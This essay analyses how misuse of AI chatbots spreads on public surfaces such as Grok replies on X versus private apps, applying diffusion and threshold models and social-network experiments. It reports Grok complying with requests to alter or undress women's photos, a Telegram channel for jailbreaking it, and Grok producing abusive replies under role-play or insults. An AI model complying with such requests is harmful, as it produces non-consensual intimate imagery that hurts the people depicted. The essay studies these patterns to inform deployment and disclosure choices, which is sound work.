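# How AI misuse spreads on public and private interfaces

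## Public and private AI interfaces, and what it means for misuse to spread

An AI chatbot can answer in public or in private. On X (formerly Twitter), a user can tag the chatbot Grok under a stranger's photograph and ask it to change the picture. Everyone who opens the thread sees the request and the result. Another user can type the same request into Grok's private app, where nobody else sees either. If Grok complies with an abusive request, both users have wronged the person in the photograph, but only the user on X has shown an audience that the request works. It is unclear whether that audience makes misuse spread faster, further or differently. The answer affects where companies should deploy their chatbots and how people should disclose flaws in them.

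The public version is fairly new. X users could tag Grok in posts from March 2025 (heise online, *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*). *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) notes that most other social media assistants, such as Meta AI on Instagram, stayed in private conversations. Meta has since tested a public version on Threads, its rival to X, where users in five countries can summon Meta AI into replies to other people's posts (Engadget, *Hey @meta.ai is that true?*). In July 2026 Meta also added the assistant to Threads' direct messages (Fielding, *All Threads users can now DM Meta AI*, 2026).

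An *interaction surface* is the place where a person uses an AI system, such as a chat window, an app, a group channel or a social network account. On a *public surface*, people other than the user see the request, the output or both by default. On a *private surface*, only the user sees the exchange, along with the provider if it keeps logs. For example, X stores Grok conversation histories. When a user deletes one, X removes it within 30 days unless it has security or legal reasons to keep it. A *closed group* is an invitation-only or hard-to-find community whose members share methods and results, so they can learn from one another even if they all use private surfaces.

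### What other people can see

An AI interface can be public in several ways. *Taken Out of Context*, danah boyd's dissertation on American teenagers' use of social network sites, identifies four properties of online publics: persistence, searchability, replicability and scalability. These also apply to a chatbot's replies, but an interface can expose a user's request without the chatbot's output, or the output without the request.

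A post that shows both a request and the AI system's output can serve as instructions, because readers learn which system was used, what wording was entered and that it worked. They can repeat it without understanding anything about the model. Someone who sees only the output, such as an altered photograph with no caption, learns that some tool can make such a picture, while the request alone shows what another person wanted but not whether the system complied.

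A post's reach also depends on whether a recommendation system shows it to strangers, not only on whether anyone may open the thread. The survey *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media* (2025) reports that changes to ranking algorithms, friction or page layout can alter that reach considerably. Public and private interfaces also differ in what the target is likely to see. A person whose photograph sits at the top of a public thread will probably see what a stranger has asked a chatbot to do with it, but has almost no chance of seeing a request made in somebody else's app.

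Five common surfaces differ on these points, roughly as shown below. A group channel here means a chat server or messaging group with a bot in it. A public feed is a stream or gallery where an AI app displays its users' creations. An API, or application programming interface, lets a developer's software send requests directly to a model.

| Surface | Who sees the request | Who sees the output | Shown together? | Ranking to strangers? | Does the target see it? |
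|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply bot | Anyone who opens the thread | Anyone who opens the thread | Yes | Sometimes | Often, if it is under the target's own post |
| Group channel | Members | Members | Usually | No | Only if the target is a member |
| Public feed | Depends on whether the app displays prompts | Anyone using the feed | Depends on the app | Yes | By chance |
| Private chat with share links | The user, then anyone who finds the link | The user, then anyone who finds the link | Yes, once shared | Through search engines, if they list the page | By chance |
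| API | The developer, and the provider if it keeps logs | The developer and the developer's customers | Not to outsiders | No | Only if someone posts the output |

Most of the reply bot's answers have tiny audiences, although it looks like the most exposed surface in the table. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs collected a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok on X between March and May 2025. The median reply got 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies, probably because users made about 80% of their requests inside existing threads, where casual readers seldom look. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) assembled about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok, in which its replies averaged 38.8 likes. The samples differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a median of zero likes in one and a mean near 39 in the other suggests that a small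 number of replies drew most of the attention. If misuse spreads on X when people see it in Grok's replies, those few replies may account for most of the spread.

### How private use becomes visible

Private use becomes public mainly through screenshots and reposted prompts. A screenshot shows that the system produced a given output. It may also show the request, but a reader has to retype it, and the person who posts the picture can crop or fake it. Anyone can paste a reposted prompt into the same system, but it comes without proof that it works, so the reader has to try it. The prompt may stop working when the provider changes the model, but a screenshot will still show people that the output was possible.

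A share link can send a conversation to one person and also make it public. When Grok users shared conversations in 2025, the chats became web pages that people could find through Google (Fortune, 2025). Some of those users presumably meant to show a conversation to only one friend.

People also advertise private tools in public. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the online communities around synthetic sexual images, describes a Reddit post from July 2025 that linked to an "undressing" bot on the messaging service Telegram and showed that it worked by displaying a video made with it. The thread drew more than 380 replies with referral links, which were still arriving in November. Some of the replies probably came from automated accounts, so the count is a better measure of promotion than of how many people used the tool. Other Reddit users in the study publicly helped each other when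 the tools failed.

Both paths require someone to share, deliberately or by mistake. With a reply bot, making the request also publishes it, so nobody has to decide to share. This is the most important difference in visibility here, but it is one of degree. More people may learn from a private interface with an active forum around it than from a reply bot whose answers get 44 views.

### The idea, the technique and the belief that it is acceptable

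A *misuse technique* is a repeatable way of getting harmful output from a system, either by simply asking for it or by getting around the system's safeguards. Techniques can spread, and so can the idea that a misuse is possible and the belief that it is acceptable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) draws a similar line between idea and technique for dangerous knowledge in general. It separates a "data hazard", such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an "idea hazard", where a general idea creates risk without detailed specifications. Merely showing that something can be done may be enough to set a capable person working on it. Bostrom also describes an "attention hazard", where pointing to an especially potent possibility can raise the risk even when the information is already public, because it shortens a huge search for someone looking for ways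 to do harm. A viral screenshot of a chatbot misbehaving shortens the search in this way even if it doesn't show the prompt.

People also seem to pick up ideas by seeing what others do in more benign settings. *A picture is worth a thousand words* (2016) tracked how content such as avatars spread between users of a virtual world. Content that others could see had up to twice the adoption rate of content they could not. Visible content also spread between people who rarely talked to each other, while hidden content spread by word of mouth among close friends. This was partly because seeing an avatar showed users something they had not known the system could do. (Everett Rogers, who studied how innovations spread, called the visibility of an innovation's results its observability.) Adopting a new avatar has no downside for anyone, so the size of the effect may not carry over to abuse, but people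 could plausibly still learn what is possible by seeing what strangers have done.

Knowing how to carry out a misuse is separate from believing it is acceptable, and a person can know how and still hold back. In Rogers's account of adoption, as summarised by UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural extension service, a person first learns about an innovation and how it works, then forms a favourable or unfavourable opinion of it, and only then decides whether to adopt it. Part of that opinion is social, and *Behavioral contagion on social media* distinguishes descriptive norms, what people think others do, from injunctive norms, what they think others approve of. The two can differ. For example, many people approve of organ donation, but far fewer register as donors.

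A public thread gives evidence of both norms. Twenty similar requests under one photograph suggest that people do this, and laughing replies suggest that they approve. Onlookers may also take a compliant answer from the chatbot as a hint that the company permits it, though this is a guess. *Understanding Bystander’s Response and Intentions in Non-Consensual Sexting* cites several studies on a closely related topic, in which risky sexual behaviour online was correlated with perceived peer approval. But people choose their friends, so the behaviour may lead to the approval as well as result from it.

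Separating the three shows why two kinds of misuse should spread differently. The first is a plain request that the system fulfils. Someone who knows that Grok will alter a stranger's photograph in a certain way can ask for it in obvious words, so they need only the idea and the belief that it is acceptable, and a glance at a thread can provide both. The second is a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to make a model produce what its safeguards would otherwise block. The would-be user of a jailbreak also needs the technique, often in exact wording, and so has to find the text, get it from someone or work it out.

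Hiding requests while leaving outputs visible should therefore hamper jailbreaks but do little about plain requests. Making the system refuse a plain request means users need a jailbreak to get the same result, but everyone who saw the earlier results still knows what the model can produce, and some of them will look for one. Grok has drawn both plain requests and jailbreaks. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind AI-made intimate images, cites a news report on X users publicly asking Grok to remove women's clothes and a later one on a Telegram channel devoted to jailbreaking it.

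The boundary between the two is not sharp. Migliarini and colleagues ran a text classifier over Grok's replies and read all 366 that it flagged, 0.09% of the replies. Most failures occurred when users asked Grok to play a character, or when they swore at it and it swore back. These are techniques of a sort, but an onlooker can learn one by reading it once. The researchers found no case in which Grok complied with a direct request for something like bomb-making instructions. They treat 0.09% as a lower bound, since X may have removed the worst replies before they collected the data, and a text classifier would miss abusive images.

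### Changing visibility and nothing else

A study could test whether visibility causes misuse to spread by keeping the system and its users the same, varying only who can see the users' exchanges with it, and measuring how misuse changes. No study has randomised the visibility of AI misuse in this way.

Comparing Grok's public replies with private chatbot logs is a poor way to test how the interface affects misuse. The systems differ, even under one name. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found that Grok follows different content rules when it replies on X than in its own app, and that the X version tolerates more abuse and hate speech. People also use the two interfaces for different purposes. In the data from Migliarini and colleagues, users often called on Grok to settle political arguments in front of an audience, whereas private logs contain more technical questions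 and creative writing. Finally, outsiders can count only public misuse, so a public interface can look worse simply because researchers can see what happens on it.

X has once changed visibility and left most other things alone, though for likes. In June 2024 it stopped showing third parties who had liked a post. Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content*, used the change to test whether people like embarrassing things more freely when others cannot see them do it. They gathered 153,704 posts from 1,045 accounts, covering eight weeks before the change and four weeks after. Some of the accounts were risky to be seen liking: politicians, political influencers, listed extremists and OnlyFans performers. Others, such as singers and gamers, were safe. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts one group's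 change from the other's:

effect = (risky after − risky before) − (safe after − safe before)

Each term is the logarithm of the expected number of likes. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a busy news week, cancels out. The estimate is valid only if the gap between the groups would have stayed steady without the policy. As a further check, the researchers compared likes with reposts on the risky accounts, because reposts remained public. They detected no effect in either comparison. In a separate survey of 203 users, some said they were modestly more willing to like risky posts in private, but the group average did not change significantly.

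That result is weak evidence against the hope that exposure deters bad behaviour, because liking a post is a minor act and the post's author could still see who had liked it. The change also hid only the likers, leaving the posts as visible as before, so the result doesn't show what onlookers learn from seeing a method work. Public misuse involves both embarrassment, which holds the user back, and example, which draws others in, so an experiment on AI would have to measure the two effects separately.

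Meta's rollout on Threads comes close to a natural experiment on whether people learn misuse from public examples. Meta AI is available in direct messages worldwide, while the public version is still being tested in a handful of markets, according to Ammon News' *Threads users can now chat with Meta AI in their DMs* (2026). If public examples do teach misuse, abusive requests in private messages should rise faster in the test countries than elsewhere, and Meta could count them the same way in both. The comparison would be imperfect because Meta may not have picked the countries at random, and posts cross borders, so users outside the test also see some of the replies. Only Meta has the logs needed to run it.

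### What to measure

"Worse" can mean several things here, and a change in visibility might improve one while harming another.

*Speed* is the time a misuse takes to get from its first known instance to, say, its thousandth user. *Number of users* counts distinct people, not outputs. In the sample from Bobek and colleagues, 76.8% of users tagged Grok only once and the top 1% accounted for 8.56% of activity, so for ordinary use on X the number of outputs roughly indicates the number of people. Misuse could well be more concentrated than ordinary use. Their automated labelling classified 0.4% of requests as harassment, too small a share to show much about who was behind it.

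*Severity* is how bad the output is. A public interface might attract many mild offences while the most serious ones stay in private chats and closed groups, so counting incidents without weighing their severity could mislead.

A public surface has its clearest potential advantage in *time to detection*. Moderators, journalists and targets can all find a persistent, searchable post. *How online misinformation works* (2025) recounts how Twitter's engineers used search after the 2021 riot at the US Capitol to identify 70,000 accounts with a record of spreading misinformation, which the company then removed. On a private surface, detection depends on the provider's logs and on whether anyone checks them. Even on a public surface, however, a human moderator would rarely intervene before Grok replied, because its median response time was 2.68 minutes.

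*Harm to the target* is the hardest to infer from a count. The clearest case is *non-consensual intimate imagery*, meaning sexual or undressed images of a real person made or shared without their consent. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined requests for AI-made nude images on the anonymous forum 4chan and found that 74.75% were for images of non-celebrities, which the paper interprets as mostly people the requesters knew. A private person may never find out that such an image exists, and then cannot ask anyone to take it down. If the image appears in a reply under their own photograph, they can report it, but friends and colleagues may already have seen it. Even 44 views can do serious harm if they come from one school.

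## What diffusion models predict when use is visible

Sociologists and marketing researchers have spent decades studying *diffusion*, the spread of a practice through a population as people learn of it and take it up. They studied things like seed corn and antibiotics, but their models make fairly definite predictions about what changes when people can see one another's use. Only some of those predictions support hiding misuse from view.

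### Rogers's five attributes

Everett Rogers argued that the speed of adoption depends on how people perceive five attributes of an innovation. TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations* lists them as relative advantage, compatibility, complexity, trialability and observability. All five apply to a misuse technique.

*Relative advantage* is how much better the innovation seems than whatever it replaces. Someone who wants a degrading picture of a stranger could learn to use image-editing software or pay somebody who already can, but it is far easier to use a chatbot that makes the picture in seconds, in the thread where the photograph was posted. A public reply also shows the picture to the target and the target's friends, which may be the main attraction for a harasser. A fraudster gains nothing from that audience and would rather avoid it.

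*Compatibility* is how well an innovation fits a person's values and past experience. Most people don't want to humiliate a stranger, which limits how many will ever take up the technique. *Complexity* is how hard the innovation seems to understand and use. A plain request is about as simple as a technique can be. Pasting a copied jailbreak is also simple, but many people who do it will give up once the text needs adapting.

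*Trialability* is how far people can try something out before committing to it, which the Open University compares to being able to "try before they buy". Chatbots are very easy to try because an attempt takes one sentence and the answer arrives within minutes. Private interfaces make trials even easier, because other people can't see a failed request and the user can reword it as often as they like. On a public interface, the first attempt appears under the user's account name before they know whether it will work, though this matters less to someone with a throwaway account. A provider can make trials harder on either kind of interface by suspending accounts after repeated attempts.

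The Open University describes *observability* as how visible the benefits of other people's use are, so seeing the use alone may not be enough. An altered photograph is itself the benefit, so a public reply shows that benefit to potential imitators. A phishing email brings a benefit only if somebody later falls for it, and a reader of the thread sees only that the chatbot wrote some text. Visibility should therefore speed up image abuse more than fraud. A public interface can also discourage misuse when the system reliably refuses, because most onlookers who see Grok refuse ten people in a row will conclude that asking is a waste of time.

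Public surfaces thus raise observability, while private ones raise trialability. When a company offers the same model on both, people can see a technique work in a public thread and then try it unseen in the app. Grok is available both ways, but its content rules differ between X and the app, so a request that works in one place may fail in the other. Rogers doesn't weight the attributes, so we can't tell from his list which surface is worse overall.

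### Corn, antibiotics and advertising

Early evidence that people adopt things because others have done so came from studies of farmers and doctors. In 1943 Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross published a study of how hybrid seed corn spread among Iowa farmers, which became a standard example of a practice passed on through social contact. In *Medical Innovation* (1966), James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how the antibiotic tetracycline spread among doctors. Their team asked 228 doctors in four small Illinois cities which colleagues they discussed medicine with or went to for advice, and used prescription records to find when 125 general practitioners first prescribed the drug. Doctors seemed to adopt it because their colleagues had.

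Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, reanalysed the data and found that marketing explained what had looked like contagion. Lederle, which launched the first tetracycline product in November 1953, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year. Van den Bulte and Lilien counted the pages of tetracycline advertising in three medical magazines, assumed that the effect of old advertisements faded by a quarter each month, and estimated each doctor's monthly chance of adopting the drug. When they left advertising out, the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for doctors whose contacts had all adopted as for doctors none of whose contacts had. When they included it, Lederle's advertising was statistically significant and none of their four measures of colleagues' influence was.

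The reanalysis doesn't prove that colleagues had no influence. Its advertising measure was the same for every doctor in a given month, and its model doesn't separate hearing about the drug from deciding to use it. The doctors' accounts suggest that these two stages differed. Asked where they first heard of tetracycline, 52% named sales representatives and 10% named colleagues. Asked for the last source they consulted before adopting it, 5% named sales representatives and 28% named colleagues. Van den Bulte and Lilien accept that strong advertising at the first stage could hide a weaker social effect at the second.

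They also argue that tetracycline was unlikely to spread by contagion because it closely resembled drugs that doctors already used and it showed results quickly, so doctors had little reason to wait for colleagues to try it. In *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2008) studied a different new drug among physicians in three cities. In the version published in 2011, they report that contagion remained after they controlled for marketing and many other possible confounds. So contagion can be real, but a rising adoption curve isn't enough to show it.

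Researchers studying AI misuse will face the same problem. If a company releases an image editor on Monday and thousands of people have made abusive requests by Wednesday, they may have copied one another, or they may each have tried the new feature on their own. Van den Bulte and Lilien quote the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas when a shower begins, responding to the rain rather than imitating one another. For AI misuse, the shared cause could be a product launch, a loosened filter, a news report or marketing, such as the referral links used by promoters of "undressing" bots.

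Adoption can follow an S-shaped curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then levelling off, even without imitation, so the curve alone doesn't show that people copied each other. It can arise when a product's price falls steadily and people differ in what they will pay. Jailbreak use could follow the same curve as jailbreaks get easier to use, with the most patient users adopting them first.

### The Bass model

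Frank Bass put outside influence and imitation into a single equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on sales of eleven products. Let F be the share of all eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and F′ the rate at which that share is growing. Then:

F′ = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The term 1 − F is the share of people who have not yet adopted. Each of them adopts at the rate p + qF. The constant p covers every influence unconnected with earlier adopters, such as advertising, news or a person's own ingenuity. The term qF grows as more people adopt, and q, the *imitation coefficient*, measures how strongly past adopters raise the rate of new adoption. F is zero at the start, so the first adopters are all due to the influences in p.

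To solve the equation, divide both sides by (p + qF)(1 − F) and integrate, which gives:

[ln(p + qF) − ln(1 − F)] / (p + q) = t + c

Nobody has adopted at time zero, so the constant c must equal ln(p)/(p + q). Rearranging for F gives:

F(t) = p(e^((p+q)t) − 1) / (p·e^((p+q)t) + q)

If q is larger than p, new adoptions rise to a peak at time ln(q/p)/(p + q) and then decline. If p is larger, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows after that, as with a blockbuster film.

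*Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model* fits the equation to 35 quarters of iPhone sales and gets p = 0.0018 and q = 0.115 per quarter, with a peak after about 36 quarters. As with tetracycline, the fitted q also includes the effect of anything else that grew along with sales, such as the number of shops stocking the phone, so it doesn't show that iPhone buyers mostly imitated each other.

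*Diffusion of New Products*, a review of the model's uses, reports the same pattern for many products in many countries. In *The Bass Model*, Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn (2007) warn that most of this evidence comes from products that succeeded, because little is known about how failures sold. Evidence about misuse techniques probably has the same bias, since outsiders hear only about the ones that spread.

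### A worked example

Visibility should mainly raise q, because more people see each past use. The following example shows how much that could matter, using invented numbers rather than data on AI misuse.

Suppose 100,000 people would eventually take up a certain technique. On any surface, 0.1% of those who haven't yet used it find it each day without anyone else's example, so p = 0.001. On a public surface q is 0.4 a day. On a private one, where people learn of it only from friends and forums, q is 0.05. The formula then gives these totals:

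| Day | Users on the public surface | Users on the private surface |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3,700 | 800 |
| 14 | 40,500 | 2,000 |
| 21 | 91,900 | 3,600 |
| 30 | 99,800 | 6,600 |
| 60 | 100,000 | 28,500 |

By day 14, the public surface has about twenty times as many misusers as the private one. New adoptions peak on day 15 on the public surface and on day 77 on the private one. Without intervention, the public surface would be much worse for months.

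Suppose the provider blocks the technique as soon as it notices it. On the public surface, journalists and targets complain, and the provider acts on day 7, when about 3,700 people have used the technique. On the private surface, nobody notices until day 60. By then about 28,500 people have used it, more than seven times as many, even though it spread far more slowly there.

This result depends on the detection times. If the provider had noticed the private misuse before about day 21, the private surface would have been the better one. Being easy to spot is an advantage for the public surface only if the provider acts quickly. If it had acted there six days later, on day 13, about 31,300 people would have used the technique on the public surface, making it the worse one again. The delay has such a large effect because the technique is gaining thousands of users a day there by then.

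The example also assumes that blocking a technique ends its use, but some people will look for another route or move to another system. The pool of potential misusers may also differ in size between the two surfaces. Public examples might tempt people who would never have had the idea, while embarrassment might put others off. Doubling the public pool would raise the day-7 figure to about 7,500, still well below 28,500.

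The example's assumed speeds are harder to defend. The iPhone's q of 0.115 was per quarter, so the example assumes imitation is about 300 times faster than that on the public surface and 40 times faster on the private one. A request to a chatbot costs far less than a phone, so faster spread is plausible, but the figure of 300 is a guess. The closest real measurements may be of how quickly attackers start exploiting newly published software flaws.

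Lilien and colleagues list other simplifications in the basic model, and two matter a lot here. The model assumes that anyone can come into contact with anyone else, but people in a closed group mostly meet each other. It also assumes that earlier adopters only encourage new ones, but a public thread full of refusals, or of people furious at the user, could discourage them.

### Thresholds

The Bass model treats potential adopters as interchangeable, whereas *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) starts from the differences between them. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before that person will, because the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks only from that point. Granovetter's main example is a riot, which gets safer to join as it grows because each rioter is less likely to be arrested.

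In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker, even though the crowds differ by only one person.

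In general, if r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, then

r(t + 1) = G(r(t))

where G(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when G(r) = r.

These predictions depend on people being able to see how many others have acted. If each person in the square were alone in a private room instead, only the person with threshold 0 would riot. A private interface limits the spread of misuse in roughly the same way, unless users hear about each other's misuse elsewhere. On a public interface, users can see how many others have misused the AI, but that count may mislead them, since a single busy thread can make a rare act look common.

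Thresholds also make it risky to judge a platform's users by how much misuse it has. Two platforms could have nearly identical users, yet one could end up with a single abuser and the other with 100, so a wave of abuse on X wouldn't show that its users are crueller than those elsewhere. A moderator might also seem able to prevent a wave by deleting the first few examples, since removing one link stopped the riot.

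*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives a reason to doubt that this would work for long. In its simulations, people usually follow their thresholds but occasionally act too early or hold back too long. Even in a setting where these errors average only 3%, outcomes become much more predictable, because somebody usually acts on a whim where a gap in thresholds would otherwise stop the cascade. Chance can even start a cascade in a group with no instigator, and the effects get stronger as groups get larger. We should therefore expect that on a platform with millions of users, somebody will act first and somebody else will follow.

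### One source or several

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, call something a *simple contagion* if one contact is enough to pass it on, as with the score of a football match. A *complex contagion* requires contact with at least two different sources, and they expect behaviour that is costly, risky or controversial to spread this way.

Seeing one source many times is different from seeing several sources. Suppose each viewing of a post has a 5% chance of persuading someone. After twenty viewings, the chance is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, even if the same person posted it every time. This is still a simple contagion. If the viewer has to see posts from two different people to be persuaded, twenty viewings of one person's posts have no effect.

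A trick that works immediately should spread much like a simple contagion. If most people frown on an act, an onlooker may need to see several examples before feeling able to do it. Many kinds of AI misuse have both features, such as an easy request for a picture that most people would be ashamed to ask for.

Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need several sources, and visibility affects them differently. The first is credibility. Somebody who hears about a jailbreak from a stranger may wait until others confirm that it works, but a reply from Grok's own account on X is convincing by itself. One reply does much less to establish legitimacy, the second reason, because it shows that one person was willing to ask but little about what everyone else thinks. The other two reasons are that taking part gets easier or more worthwhile as others join, and that excitement builds in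 a crowd. Both apply more to a pile-on in a public thread than to someone using an app alone.

A reader might learn a technique from one post but use it only after seeing five other people use it. A count of abusive requests would then understate how many people know how to make one. If using it later came to seem acceptable, misuse could rise quickly without anyone learning anything new.

The two kinds of contagion should also spread by different routes. A *long tie* connects people who otherwise have few contacts in common, such as a villager and a cousin in the city. One long tie can carry a simple contagion into a new community. A complex contagion needs what Centola and Macy call a *wide bridge*, meaning enough ties between two communities that people on one side see several adopters on the other. A working jailbreak could spread from a hacking forum to a school through one pupil, while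 the habit of using AI to undress classmates in photos would need several pupils who had seen it done.

Public social media may weaken this contrast. *Complex contagions* (2022) describes long-distance wide bridges on sites like Facebook that let people reinforce one another's behaviour. A busy public thread has a similar effect because it shows a stranger many participants at once. The theory is also disputed. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) finds that long ties speed up complex contagions too if people sometimes act before their thresholds are met. Centola had tested the original idea in a 2010 experiment on online networks, but the dispute makes the prediction about routes less certain than the simpler prediction that people need to see more examples before they copy an act others frown on.

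### Broadcasts and chains

A technique can reach 10,000 people because one account showed it to all of them, or because each person showed it to a few others. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, devised a measure to tell these apart. They draw a tree in which each person who posted something hangs from the person they got it from, and then take the average distance between every pair of people in it:

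v(T) = (sum of d(i, j) over all ordered pairs i ≠ j) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of people in the tree T, and d(i, j) is the number of steps between people i and j. If 100 people repost something directly from one account, any two of them are two steps apart and each is one step from the account, so the average is just under 2. If the same 101 people form a single chain, each copying the one before, the average is 34.

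Goel and colleagues applied the measure to about 1.2 billion Twitter posts linking to videos, pictures, news stories and petitions between July 2011 and June 2012. Each new introduction of an item started a separate tree. These trees averaged 1.3 posts, including the first, and only about one in 4,000 reached 100 posts. Those that did ranged from almost pure broadcasts to long branching trees. But even picture and video trees with 10,000 posts or more had a median score below 3. Petitions scored between 7 and 8, and the researchers think this may be because petitions lacked large accounts promoting them. For pictures and videos, popularity had essentially no correlation with the score. Popularity seemed to depend most consistently on the size of the largest single broadcast.

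They also found that the kind of spread is hard to infer from growth over time. In a sample of cascades of similar size, the most broadcast-like and the most chain-like had growth curves of almost the same shape. A Bass curve fitted to daily totals of misuse would therefore be a poor guide to whether people were learning from a celebrity or from their friends.

Results from the Chinese platform Weibo are similar. In *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020), the median score for cascades of up to 3,000 posts rises only from 1.97 to 2.26 as they get larger. But the exact scores depend on guesses about who copied whom. Goel and colleagues assumed that each person copied the account they followed that had posted the item most recently, which was right about 95% of the time when users credited a source. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) shows that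 different ways of reconstructing the cascades produce significantly different distributions of scores.

The bigger limitation in applying the Twitter data to AI misuse is that reposting a picture takes one click and is a different act from making one. Many people repost abuse to condemn it. The data show how exposure to a technique might spread, but whether people who see it go on to use it still depends on their thresholds.

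### A post by a very large account

These models make different predictions about what happens when someone with millions of followers shows off a misuse technique. The predictions can be compared with what happened after Elon Musk, who owns X and has millions of followers there, posted about Grok on 31 December 2025.

If Goel and colleagues' results apply here, most people who hear of the technique will learn of it directly from that post, and the tree will be wide and shallow. Taking the post down within the first hour could prevent much of the exposure. If the technique instead spread through thousands of small accounts, a moderator would have no single post to remove.

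In the Bass model, the post acts as a sudden burst of outside influence. Suppose that in the worked example it persuades 2,000 people to use the technique on the first day. That gives the technique a head start of about five and a half days on the public surface and 14 days on the private one. If the provider still takes seven days to block the public technique, about 27,400 people will have used it, compared with 3,700 without the post. That is almost as many as had used the technique on the private surface by day 60 without the post. If the post's prominence leads the provider to block the public technique by day 2, about 4,600 people will have used it.

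In Granovetter's model, the large account is an instigator whom everyone can see, so it sets off everyone with a threshold of one. People with higher thresholds wait until they see more people join in. Centola and Macy's distinction between simple and complex contagion leads to a similar prediction, because a celebrity is one source, however large the audience, unless fame makes people count it as several. Ordinary users who try the technique in the replies would add further sources. The post alone should therefore be enough to spread a technique that hardly anyone minds, while the number of people who take up a shameful one should depend on how many visibly try it in the replies.

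The timing of requests could help to tell these apart. If misuse jumps within minutes of the post, one example was probably enough for many people. If it rises only as replies accumulate, they were probably waiting to see others do it first. The tetracycline problem would remain, though, because an owner tends to promote a feature just as it reaches users, and a jump that day could come from the post, the launch or the news coverage of both.

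## Randomised experiments on seeing what others do

We can't tell from the tetracycline data how much doctors imitated one another, because nobody controlled what each doctor saw. An experimenter can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees other people's behaviour. The two groups will then differ only by chance in everything else, including the advertising that reaches them. If the groups are large and they then act differently, the cause is what one group saw and the other didn't.

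None of the experiments below involved a chatbot, and nobody seems to have randomised whether people see others' prompts to an AI system or its refusals. Most of the experiments concern harmless acts such as sharing a link or joining a forum. But they measure quantities that are only assumptions in the diffusion models, such as how much more likely people are to do something after seeing it done.

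### Seeing a friend's link

The largest of these experiments covered 253 million Facebook users and 76 million links over seven weeks in 2010. *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion* (Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues, 2012) reports the results. When somebody posted a link, Facebook could randomly assign a given friend to see it in the news feed as usual or never to see it there. Each link still reached over 99% of its potential audience, so the experiment hardly affected its spread.

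Users who could see a friend's link shared it 0.191% of the time, compared with 0.025% for users from whom Facebook hid it. Seeing the link therefore made sharing 7.37 times as likely (95% confidence interval 7.23 to 7.72). It also cut the median delay between the friend's post and the user's from 20 hours to 6.

As in the tetracycline data, apparent imitation can have another cause. The people who shared a link without seeing it in their feed presumably read the same websites as their friends or got the link by email. Someone studying ordinary Facebook data would have counted them as imitators, and they would have made up about one in eight of the apparent cases. Their posts also clustered in time around their friends' posts, and they were more likely to share a link when several friends had, even though they couldn't see this in the feed.

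The effect is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms, with about 166 extra sharers per 100,000 people who see a link. If people copied abusive requests at that rate, every 14 Grok replies with a typical 44 views each would lead to about one extra abuser, and a post with 10 million views would lead to about 16,600. The real rate is probably lower, since asking for an abusive picture is a bigger step than sharing a link.

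Bakshy and colleagues also found that, among people who could see a link, those who had recently received three comments from the friend who posted it were 2.83 times as likely to share it as those who had received none. Each close friend had more influence than each distant contact, but distant contacts were so much more numerous that they accounted for most of the sharing that the feed caused. This is some reason to expect people to copy strangers on a public interface, although Facebook users have agreed to connect with even their distant contacts, unlike strangers in a thread on X.

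### An app that announced its own use

Aral and Walker (2011), in *Creating Social Contagion Through Viral Product Design*, varied the product, whereas the Facebook experiment varied what the audience saw. Varying the product makes their trial the closest to the choice a chatbot maker faces. They worked with a company whose Facebook app let people share opinions about films. Over 44 days they recruited 9,687 users, mostly through advertisements, and randomly assigned each user to one of three versions of the app. They then measured how quickly the users' 1.4 million friends adopted it.

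One version could send automatic notices. When a user named a favourite film or wrote a review, the app told a random selection of their friends, with no effort on the user's part. Another version sent the same notices and also let users pick friends and send them personal invitations. The control version did neither. The statistical model was

λₖ(t) = λ₀ₖ(t) · e^(Xβ)

where λₖ(t) is the rate at which a user's k-th friend adopts the app at time t, λ₀ₖ(t) is the baseline rate, and X records which version the user had. The factor e^β is then the number of times faster that friends adopt because of the version.

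| Version | Users | Friends' adoption rate compared with control | Similar chatbot design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 405 | 1 | Private chat with no share button |
| Automatic notices | 4,600 | 3.46 | Reply bot |
| Automatic notices and invitations | 4,682 | 4.44 | Reply bot whose users can also send results to friends |

Personal invitations were much more persuasive than automatic notices. One in ten invitations led a friend to install the app, compared with about one in a hundred notices. But notices led to more installations overall, 666 compared with 16, because the app sent 69,980 of them without anybody having to decide to share, while users sent only 160 invitations.

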